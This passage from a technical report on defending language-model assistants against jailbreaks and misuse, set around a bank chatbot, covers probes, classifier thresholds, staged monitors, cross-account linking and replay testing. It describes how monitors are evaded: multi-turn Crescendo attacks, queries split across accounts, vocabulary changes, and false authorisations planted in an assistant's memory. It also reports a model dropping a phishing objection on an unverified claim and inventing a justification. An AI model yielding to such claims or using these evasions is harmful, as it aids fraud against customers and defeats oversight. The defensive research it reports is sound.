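1. It adds the beginning of a compliant reply, "Sure", to the user's text.
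2. It computes the gradient of the model's error in predicting that reply, using only parameters that matter most for safety.
3. It compares the gradient with the average for known unsafe prompts. The more closely the two point in the same direction, the higher the score.

Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to conversations by moving a window over the user's messages, scoring the text in each position and keeping the highest score. They left out the assistant's answers because they wanted to stop an attack before the model wrote anything. The attacks were the 537 conversations in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks and the 149 successful Crescendo attacks. The harmless set was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, similar in length to the human-written attacks. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

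| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Three | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

The best setting caught only 51% of the human attacks when it flagged 10% of the harmless conversations. The three-message version had an AUROC of 0.984 against synthetic harmless conversations, but the threshold chosen on that data flagged 91% of the WildChat conversations. Some of those flags may have been correct, because Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates in WildChat and deliberately left them in.

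The results for long conversations support the dilution explanation, in which harmless messages add gradients that point in other directions. When the user wrote at least seven messages, scoring each message separately gave an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for scoring them all together. On Qwen, however, scoring all messages together worked best, so dilution cannot be a general rule. Three attempted fixes, including a reference gradient built from multi-turn attacks, did not improve the detector.

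Sheta and colleagues point out that the user's messages in Crescendo attacks are neutral and formal, and that the harmful content usually appears first in the model's answers, which GradSafe never receives. Differences in length may also have lowered the scores. The Crescendo attacks had a median of three user messages, while 63% of the harmless conversations had more than three and so had more chances to produce a high score. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the version that scored all messages together produced only one score per conversation and still usually ranked the attacks below harmless conversations.

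Gradient detection also requires much more computation than a probe. Computing a gradient typically takes about three times as much work as processing the text once, and this method repeats it for every new user message.

### Activations during an attack

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied how well activations separate harmful from harmless conversations as an attack proceeds. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with the automated attacks Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They averaged a model's activations over harmful conversations and subtracted the average over harmless ones to get a direction. A new conversation's score depends on how far its activations lie along this direction. The training conversations came from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals matched by topic, and the test used 50 goals of each kind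 from another source.

The separation was weak in early turns and clearer in later ones, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was strongest in the middle and later layers. The full conversation gave the best results, and removing the history or merging it into one message generally made them worse. Directions learned from one attack method worked only partly on the others, and transfer was weakest when it involved X-Teaming. A probe for live use would therefore need training examples from several kinds of attack.

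Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm. If so, a probe could still detect an attack after the model has failed to refuse.

The evidence for this is only correlational. As Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge, later messages may be more explicit. Many of the harmless test goals, such as how to cook a turkey, are also easy to distinguish from the harmful ones by topic. The abstract reports the growing separation at the marker that ends the user's turn, but the method section assigns the harmfulness analysis to the last token before it, so it is unclear which token a monitor should use. The choice could matter, since earlier work on Crescendo found that activations for the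 model's own answers moved towards those of harmless text as the conversation went on.

The full history helped in Husieva and Alvarez's study but hurt GradSafe, even though both used Llama 3.1 8B. Husieva and Alvarez used the activations at one position after the model had processed the conversation, whereas GradSafe computed one gradient for the user's combined messages. Sheta and colleagues also used harmless conversations that were much harder to distinguish from attacks. These results suggest that how much the history helps depends on how the monitor condenses it.

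### Before the answer is complete

A probe can run on the user's message before the model writes anything. Sheta and colleagues argue for acting this early because by the time another system checks a harmful answer, it may already have reached the user or a log, and an agent may already have acted. But a monitor that runs this early has no answer to check for sufficiency.

A probe can also run while the model is writing. Kramár and colleagues show how an attention probe can update its score for each new token:

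new average = old average + *β* × (new token's value − old average)

Here *β* is the new token's share of the total attention weight so far. The probe stores only two numbers for each weighted average and doesn't need to process earlier tokens again. In principle, such a probe could stop the assistant in exchange 6 as it began to write the account details, so the bank would not have to hold back every answer until it was complete. But Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on inputs, so it is unknown how early or how reliably the probes would detect a harmful answer.

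### Harm or topic

A probe may learn to detect a topic or certain phrases instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on Gemma 3 4B was 99.6% accurate on data like its training set but only 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which simple word-count classifiers did as well as probes.

Tsatsos tested this objection on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as killing a computer process and killing a person. The probes had an AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The text classifiers were also very simple, and a trained guard model would have been a harder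 test. The objection therefore still stands in part, though training pairs matched by topic, like those Husieva and Alvarez used, should reduce the problem.

### After a model update

An operator can keep a text-based monitor after replacing the target model, but a probe depends on a particular model's activations. Tsatsos applied probes trained on four base models to later versions, including chat models and models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The AUROC never fell by more than 0.015.

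Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found larger losses. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, but in only 1.9% after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Probes for private information were the most fragile, losing at least that much in 57% of tests across all updates, which would matter to the bank. Duan then used unlabelled text to realign the updated model's activations with the old ones, and counted all 111 affected probes as repaired. That standard was lenient, because a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70.

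An update to the target model can also change a probe's false-positive rate while barely changing its AUROC. If an update raised the first activation in the earlier three-number example by 1 for every message, every score would rise by 0.8. The ranking would not change, but more harmless messages would cross a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect in 18 tests with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

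Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of the study's first phase and required no new labels. Realignment was less reliable. With one of the two methods that Shire and Kim tried, the rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid such repairs. It describes activations relative to a set of reference examples, so that the same probe can work on different models.

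Tsatsos, Duan, and Shire and Kim all tested single prompts. An operator that monitors conversations should therefore also keep a set of complete harmless ones, run them through each new version of the model, and check the old probe's false-positive rate before relying on it.

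## Setting thresholds and running monitors on live traffic

Attacks are rare in live traffic, so even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* reports that Zscaler's two-level classifier caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. The table applies these rates to a million live conversations, assuming that one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is an attack.

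| | Benchmark | One attack in 1,000 | One attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 14,038 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks | 5,856 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | about 5,391 | 921 | 92 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 231 | about 27,970 | about 28,000 |
| Precision | 95.9% | 3.2% | 0.33% |

The classifier is equally good in all three columns. Its recall divided by its false-positive rate is about 33, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 33. In the benchmark, the odds before a flag are 5,856 to 8,182, and a flag raises them to more than 23 to 1. With one attack in 1,000, the odds before a flag are 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 30.

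For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% if one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, or 0.009% if one in 10,000 is. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, and this benchmark has 8,182. The 2.8% may also not hold on live traffic, because a bank's customers ask different questions from the users in public datasets.

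### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a missed attack costs the bank £2,000, blocking an honest customer costs £20, and a human review costs £5. Suppose also that reviewers are always right and that the assistant holds back its answer until they finish. If *p* is the probability that a conversation is an attack, the expected costs are:

- £2,000 × *p* for letting it continue
- £20 × (1 − *p*) for blocking it
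- £5 for reviewing it

Letting the conversation continue is cheapest when *p* is below 5/2,000, or 0.25%. Blocking is cheapest above 1 − 5/20, or 75%, and review is cheapest in between. Without reviewers, the bank should block when *p* is above 20/2,020, or about 1%.

If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, *p* averages 3.2% for conversations flagged by the Zscaler classifier. Blocking all of them would prevent £1.84 million in losses and cost about £559,000 in false blocks. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the same policy would prevent £184,000 in losses and cost £560,000. Reviewing the flags would cost about £140,000, so it would still be worthwhile, but only just.

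However, few customers will wait in a chat for a reviewer. If the bank delivers the answer first and reviews it later, staff may still be able to freeze the account before any money moves. If this later review prevents half of the loss, it costs £5 plus £1,000 × *p* and is the cheapest option only when *p* is between 0.5% and about 1.5%. Above about 1.5%, the bank should block immediately.

Staff time also limits the number of reviews. Reviewing the 28,893 flags in the example with 1,000 attacks would take about 1,445 hours at three minutes each.

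### Turning scores into probabilities

These rules need a calibrated monitor, meaning that about 10% of the conversations it scores at 10% are attacks. Attacks made up 49% of the Zscaler training set, so the classifier's scores will be much too high for live traffic even if they are accurate for that set.

The operator can correct for this if attacks in live traffic resemble those in training, and harmless conversations do too. The operator converts the score to odds, multiplies by the live odds of an attack, and divides by the odds of an attack in the training set. With one attack in 1,000 live conversations, the last two steps together multiply the score's odds by about 0.00104. A score of 0.5 then means a 0.1% probability of an attack, a score of 0.99 means 9.3%, and a score of 0.999 means 51%.

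With the bank's costs and immediate review, the review threshold of 0.25% corresponds to a score of about 0.71, and the blocking threshold of 75% to about 0.9997. Few test conversations will score that close to 1, so the bank couldn't set the blocking threshold reliably. If the scores are also distorted in other ways, the operator can use labelled conversations to fit a curve from scores to observed attack rates, such as the S-shaped curve used in Platt scaling.

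An operator with few known attacks can instead choose the share of ordinary traffic it is willing to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of two Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat. On live traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, so the operator still has to check the rate after deployment.

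### Estimating recall without full labels

Reviewers can check how many flags are correct by reading the flagged conversations. To estimate recall, the share of attacks that the monitor catches, they also need to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

In the example with 1,000 attacks, the monitor passes 971,107 conversations, including 79 attacks. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and find 32 attacks, which implies about 925 attacks among all flagged conversations. If they also read 5,000 of the passed conversations, they will probably find no attacks, because the expected number is 0.4.

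Finding no attacks in a sample of 5,000 shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The monitor could still have missed as many as 583 attacks, which would make its recall as low as 61%. A single attack in the sample would represent 194 missed attacks and give an estimated recall of 83%.

Reviewers can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 79 missed attacks are among the 50,000 highest-scoring conversations that passed. A sample of 5,000 from this group would contain about six attacks, each representing ten. Reviewers still need a random sample from the rest, because unfamiliar kinds of attack may get low scores.

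At the bank, reviewers would also need customers' later complaints and the register of authorised helpers, because the transcript alone may not reveal fraud. The bank could collect the reviewers' labels before blocking anyone by running the monitor in shadow mode, in which it scores live traffic but takes no action.

### Two stages and overlapping errors

Running a strong monitor on every exchange may take too much compute. A two-stage system checks all traffic with a lighter monitor and passes suspicious exchanges to the strong one. If the strong monitor uses three times as much compute as the lighter one and receives 10% of traffic, the system uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 times the lighter monitor's compute per exchange, compared with 3 times for running the strong monitor on everything.

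Suppose the low-compute monitor flags 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless conversations, while the strong one, tested on all traffic, flags 90% and 0.5%. The system blocks a conversation only if both monitors flag it. Multiplying the rates gives a recall of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but these figures are correct only if the monitors' errors are independent. In practice, both monitors may well flag the same harmless conversation, such as one in which a customer asks about a relative's account.

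| | Independent errors | Strong monitor flags only what the cheap one also flags |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.5% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per million conversations | about 500 | about 5,000 |
| Precision with one attack in 1,000 | 63% | 15% |

The overlap in the monitors' errors raises recall slightly but multiplies false alarms by ten. If either monitor can block a conversation by itself, overlapping errors reduce recall instead. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, such a system would miss 0.5% of attacks if the errors were independent, but it misses 5% if the strong monitor also misses every attack that the other one misses.

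The operator should measure the strong monitor's error rates on the conversations that the lightweight monitor escalates to it. If the lightweight monitor escalates 10% of harmless conversations and the strong monitor flags 3% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.3%. The operator should also send the strong monitor a small random sample of the conversations that weren't escalated, to find out what the lightweight monitor misses.

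### Systems at Anthropic and OpenAI

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe four versions of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earliest used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers could evade it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by getting an answer in coded language that made sense only when read with the question.

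Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes. This increased the compute the safeguards used by 50%. In the third version, a smaller classifier screened traffic first and passed about 10% of it to a larger one.

The fourth version starts with a probe of the target model's internal activity. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The final score combines the two, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran this version in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

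The table compares the four versions. A serious failure is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused | Serious failures | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
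| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | about 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for a system in 2025. The reduction is real, but the final version refuses slightly more often than the two before it. The 0.05% also includes any attacks that the system correctly flagged, so it is not a false-positive rate. A bank should not expect a similar figure for fraud, because fraud is much harder to distinguish from ordinary banking questions than weapons production is from ordinary use.

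Staging explains only part of the drop in compute. The third version uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer large classifier with a more efficient pipeline accounts for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for staging. The further eightfold saving came mostly from replacing the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute.

The evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker, because there were so few failures. If the final version failed as often per query as the third, the red team would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one failure. Even at the earliest version's failure rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The versions also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed between some of the tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third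 version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different monitors ranked attack attempts. The probe and the large classifier agreed less than the two classifiers did, which helps explain why combining the probe with the large classifier worked well. But this comparison used only attacks, so it doesn't show how much the monitors' false alarms overlap.

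They describe OpenAI's 2025 systems as staged too, with a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about a high-risk topic, such as biology, before a more expensive check. They give no refusal rates or costs for these systems. A topic filter would send many harmless biology questions to the second stage, but it might be harder to evade than a filter that looks for signs of an attack, because making a biology question look harmless doesn't change its topic.

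### Matching the response to the evidence

A block is only one of several possible responses to a flag. The bank could use these, from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What the bank does | Effect on an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Stores the score and the reason for it | Some loss of privacy |
| Raise scrutiny | Uses a stronger monitor or checks the register | A short delay |
| Answer safely | Explains the general rules without giving customer data | An incomplete answer |
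| Block | Withholds one answer | A rephrased question or a phone call |
| End the conversation | Closes the chat | Having to start again |
| Review the account | Examines related conversations and may suspend access | Possible loss of service |

Each response needs its own threshold. Suppose a register check costs an honest customer £1 in delay and would prevent the whole £2,000 loss. The check is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the average *p* is 0.1%, so the bank should check the register before every disclosure instead of waiting for a flag.

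A more severe response is justified only by the additional loss it prevents. If wrongly suspending an account costs £1,000, and suspending an attacker's account prevents £1,000 of further losses, the bank should be at least 50% sure that the account belongs to an attacker before suspending it. A single flag is far from sufficient, because at a false-positive rate of 2.8%, an honest customer who uses the chat 40 times a year can expect about one false flag a year.

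### Attacks across sessions

A monitor that examines each conversation separately cannot detect an attack split across several conversations. Attackers do split projects across sessions and files, according to Mascellino's account of a 4 August 2026 analysis by Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. Talos examined prompt logs from attackers' own computers, where they had used coding assistants including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It found no sophisticated encoding or evasion techniques, and concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection".

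The other common method was to claim ownership of the systems under attack, and the claim often went unchecked. Some attackers wrote general authorisations into the assistant's persistent memory or configuration files, so that the claim applied to every later session. A monitor therefore needs to read those files as well as the conversation. In one bulk-mail operation, the model first treated the work as close to phishing, then dropped its objection after one unverified claim that the recipients were the operator's own users. It also supplied its own justification, which the dataset names contradicted.

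These logs show that simple methods can work, but not how often they do. Mascellino does not report the number of attackers or their success rates, and logs from attackers' computers may overrepresent people who found the tools useful. Refusals did not always end an operation, since one attacker switched to an uncensored model that completed the work.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether linking a user's queries helps counter misuse. They generated difficult multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity, and kept only those that safety-trained models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. In the attack, a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. On 50 biology questions, GPT-5 answered correctly in 1.3% of direct attempts, while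 the best splitting method reached 50.6%, partly through guessing.

Llama Guard could barely distinguish parts of these attacks from parts of permitted questions. Its AUROC was 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on similar attacks raised the AUROC to 0.76.

Brown and colleagues then moved from classifying single queries to classifying users. Checking only a user's most recent queries worked when many of them were harmful, but attackers could evade the check by asking harmless questions until the harmful ones were no longer recent. The alternative stores up to 30 of the user's most suspicious queries, however old, and gives them to a second model. Once that model labels the user harmful, the system refuses all later requests from that user.

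This raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B. Precision still fell as harmful queries became a smaller share of an attacker's traffic. The simulated users were random samples of up to 400 queries, so the test may have rewarded counting suspicious queries more than recognising that they belonged to one plan. On live traffic, frequent users would also be at a disadvantage, because the 30 most suspicious of 4,000 harmless queries will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

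### Linking different accounts

A buffer for each user fails if the attacker uses several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link conversations by content instead. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores the new request in its own context.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, each containing similar conversations from any account. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
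3. The system escalates the request if it is suspicious by itself, or if the cluster's most suspicious entries have a high enough combined score.
4. A language model then reads the request together with the most suspicious related conversations and decides whether to refuse it.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less time than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

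The test mixed harmless traffic with cyberattacks that one model had divided among several others. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
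| 100 | Linked | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linked | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Linking clearly helped at both ratios, but it is uncertain how well it would work in live traffic, where attacks may be much rarer than one conversation in 100. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Even in their test, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. The definition of success is also generous, because refusing one part of an attack doesn't necessarily stop the others.

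Six red teamers with full access to the monitor then attacked it over two months. They found that changing vocabulary could spread one attack across several clusters, and that ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster and cause false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues compared each request with several related clusters and removed duplicate entries. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them under different accounts. When red teamers planted false approvals to influence the language model that makes the final decision, the monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

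Each way of linking conversations has its own errors:

- **Account:** This is the simplest link, but it misses attackers with several accounts and combines people who share one.
- **Time:** Several new accounts that become active in quick succession may belong to one attacker, or to a company whose staff have just started using the product. A patient attacker can leave long gaps.
- **Content:** Similar requests can connect different accounts, but they also connect strangers with the same ordinary problem. Hundreds of the bank's customers may ask how to help an older relative.

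Account links can still be useful against determined attackers. Both papers cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers split an espionage operation against thirty targets into small tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not say how the attackers spread the work across identities, so the case doesn't show that account links would stop someone who changes accounts often.

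An operator can make new accounts harder to obtain by checking payment details or identity documents. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service cannot link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can keep retrying, no monitor can both stop the attack and keep false blocks low. But they also argue that stronger identity checks would reduce users' access and privacy.

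Linking also reduces privacy, even without identity checks. The operator has to keep conversations for longer, and a reviewer who investigates one user may read messages from several others. A mistaken link can make an honest person look suspicious because of what a stranger wrote. Deleting records sooner reduces these risks, but an attacker can then wait until the earlier evidence is gone before continuing the attack.

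The bank's attacker wants a particular customer's data, so the bank has a less intrusive option. It can link conversations by the customer record they concern, whichever account or device the caller uses. If one caller asks for the form and another claims to have sent it in, both conversations appear under the elderly woman's record. The bank needs a log of which conversations concerned which record, but not a searchable history of everything customers have written.

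## Replaying conversations to test whether a mitigation changed the outcome

A block in the bank's log doesn't prove that the mitigation worked. The caller may still get the data by another route, or the intervention may have changed nothing. For example, if the monitor tells the assistant at exchange 5 not to discuss the account, the assistant might have sent the caller to a branch even without that instruction. A monitor that checks finished answers provides better evidence because the bank can read the withheld answer, but that answer doesn't show what the caller obtained afterwards.

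To measure the effect of a mitigation, the bank needs to know how the same conversations would have gone without it. It can estimate this by replaying recorded conversations, which means running them through the assistant again to generate new answers.

### The procedure

A replay test compares two versions of each conversation, called arms:

1. Freeze the record. Store every message, the system prompt, the results of database lookups, the sampling settings and the exact version of the model.
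2. Choose the point of intervention, which is the first message at which the mitigation would act. Everything before it stays as recorded.
3. From that point, run one arm unchanged and one with the mitigation.
4. Regenerate every later answer in both arms, and keep the user's messages as recorded.
5. Repeat both arms with several random seeds, using the same seeds in each.
6. Give the results to a judge in random order, without revealing which arm they came from.

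Before changing anything, the bank should check that the replay works. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agent failures, re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each result matches the record byte for byte. A bank that uses a model through a provider's interface can rarely expect the answers to match exactly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that these interfaces can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next token.

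A replay must not open live customer records either. When the assistant repeats a recorded lookup, it can receive the stored result, but it may also make a new request, which has no stored result. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a second language model simulate the results of a coding assistant's tool calls, as they describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They then showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated run in only 11.6% of cases at first, but in 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only network access. The bank could build a simpler simulator that uses artificial customer records.

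The test should intervene at the point where the mitigation would have triggered. The bank knows that the caller lies in exchange 5, but if the monitor would have triggered only at exchange 6, the test has to start there. The test should also include conversations in which the mitigation never acts. If it acts in 40 of 100 attacks and stops all 40, it has stopped 40% of the attacks, not 100%. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) compares several mitigations fairly by starting every arm at the earliest user message that any of the interventions changes, so that each arm regenerates the same number of answers.

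Regenerating the answers matters because the recorded ones already contain the harm. If the mitigated arm kept the recorded answer from exchange 6, the account number would be in the context, and the assistant could repeat it in exchange 7.

A standard block message shows the judge which arm a conversation came from, so the bank can replace it with an ordinary refusal before judging. The judge will still make mistakes, and the bank has to measure those separately.

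### Seeds and repetitions

A seed determines the random choices in sampling each token. If both arms use the same seed, they produce the same token whenever the model assigns the same probabilities to the next token in each. Differences between the arms are then less likely to be due to chance.

Suppose a conversation produces a leak in 70% of runs without the mitigation and 20% of runs with it. With independent seeds, the variance of the difference between one run of each is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.37. In the best case for shared seeds, every seed that produces a leak with the mitigation also produces one without it. The difference is then 1 for half of the seeds and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.25. The bank would need about a third fewer runs for the same precision.

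In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found that shared seeds cut the number of samples needed to compare related models on standard benchmarks by up to 75%. Their proofs cover single-token answers, and one also requires the models to be similar. The saving will probably be smaller in a replay, because the arms have different contexts as soon as the mitigation changes an answer. Some providers don't let customers set a seed, but the bank can still run each conversation equally often in both arms. Comparing each conversation with itself removes much of the noise even without shared seeds.

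One run per conversation is not enough to classify it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and recommends at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. For an average over many conversations, extra runs bring diminishing returns. With *n* conversations and *k* seeds each, the variance of the average difference is

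(*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*,

where *B* is the variance between conversations and *W* the variance between runs of the same conversation. If *n* = 100, *B* = 0.05 and *W* = 0.25, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with one seed, 7 with three and 5 with ten. No number of seeds can bring it below 4, so after a few runs each the bank gains more by adding conversations.

### Why the unchanged arm is necessary

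Suppose the bank takes 100 recorded conversations in which the assistant leaked data and replays each one twice, once unchanged and once with the mitigation in place. The assistant leaks data in 70 of the unchanged replays and 20 of the mitigated ones, so the mitigation prevented 50 of the 70 leaks that would have happened, or 71%. Comparing the mitigated replays with the original recordings would give 80%, because it would count as prevented the 30 leaks that did not recur even without the mitigation.

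Leaks disappear on a rerun mainly because conversations were added to the bank for having leaked. If a conversation leaks on half of its runs, it enters the bank after one of those runs, and the next run still has a 50% chance of being harmless. The original judge may also have marked some harmless answers as leaks, and judging a new answer will correct some of those errors.

*ReplayRCA* includes this comparison in its formula. It replaces one of an agent's actions, continues the run five times, and measures the success rate. It then subtracts the success rate of five continuations in which the agent repeats its original action, which it calls a paired placebo. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a similar baseline, in which only the random draw at one step changes, and reports outcomes as distributions with confidence intervals.

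A difference between the record and the unchanged arm can also reveal a faulty replay. Williams and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, generated the next answer with an unreleased model, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. In their worst forecast for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of a behaviour per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations and compared the results with its real answers. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

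Replays with and without the mitigation run on the same test system, so comparing them cancels out some of this error, unless the system prevents the failure altogether. If rerunning 100 recorded leaks with nothing changed reproduces only five, the bank should fix its replay before drawing any conclusion about the mitigation.

### The final answer and the worst later answer

The judge can score only the last answer in each arm, or score every answer after the point of intervention and keep the worst score. Scoring only the last answer is simpler and needs fewer judgements. But if the bank's caller gets the account details in exchange 6 and says thank you in exchange 7, the last answer is a polite goodbye in both arms, and scoring it alone would reveal no leak in either arm.

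Scoring the worst later answer catches the leak, but as with a running risk score, each additional answer adds a chance of a false alarm, so both arms need the same number of later answers. The judge should read each answer together with everything before it and decide whether the conversation has reached the harm-enabling turn.

For the bank, the worst later answer is the better main measure, because a leak does harm no matter what the assistant writes next. The final answer is still useful as a second measure, because if it improves much more than the worst answer, the mitigation may be acting too late.

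### Paired outcomes and McNemar's test

Each conversation gives a pair of outcomes, one from each arm. Suppose the bank replays 200 recorded attacks, including some that failed at the time, and gets these results from one run per arm:

| | Safe with mitigation | Unsafe with mitigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe when unchanged | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Safe when unchanged | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

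The mitigation reduces unsafe outcomes from 42% to 15%. This net drop of 27 percentage points reflects 60 conversations that became safe and six that became unsafe. Those six don't show up in a comparison of the totals, but they are worth reading closely because a mitigation can cause leaks of its own, for example if a clarifying question prompts the caller to supply a more convincing story. A bank limited to recorded failures that failed again on the unchanged rerun would also exclude them.

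McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. If the mitigation had no effect, a conversation would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. With *b* changes to safe and *c* changes to unsafe, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (60 − 6)²/66 = 2,916/66 ≈ 44.2.

By chance, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests. The formula leaves out the 134 conversations with the same outcome in both arms because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, such pairs carry no information about a difference between the two measurements. That paper also subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more conservative and gives a statistic of 42.6 here.

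When few outcomes change, the bank should calculate the exact probability instead. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight improvements, one deterioration and 11 ties. Leaving out the ties, the probability of a split at least that uneven is the probability of at most one head or at most one tail in nine coin tosses, which is 20/512, or about 4%. For the bank's split of 60 to 6, it is about three in a trillion.

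The test does not measure the size of the effect, which also depends on the number of agreeing pairs. The same 66 changes among 2,000 conversations would be a reduction of only 2.7 points. In the bank's example, the reduction is 27 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way.

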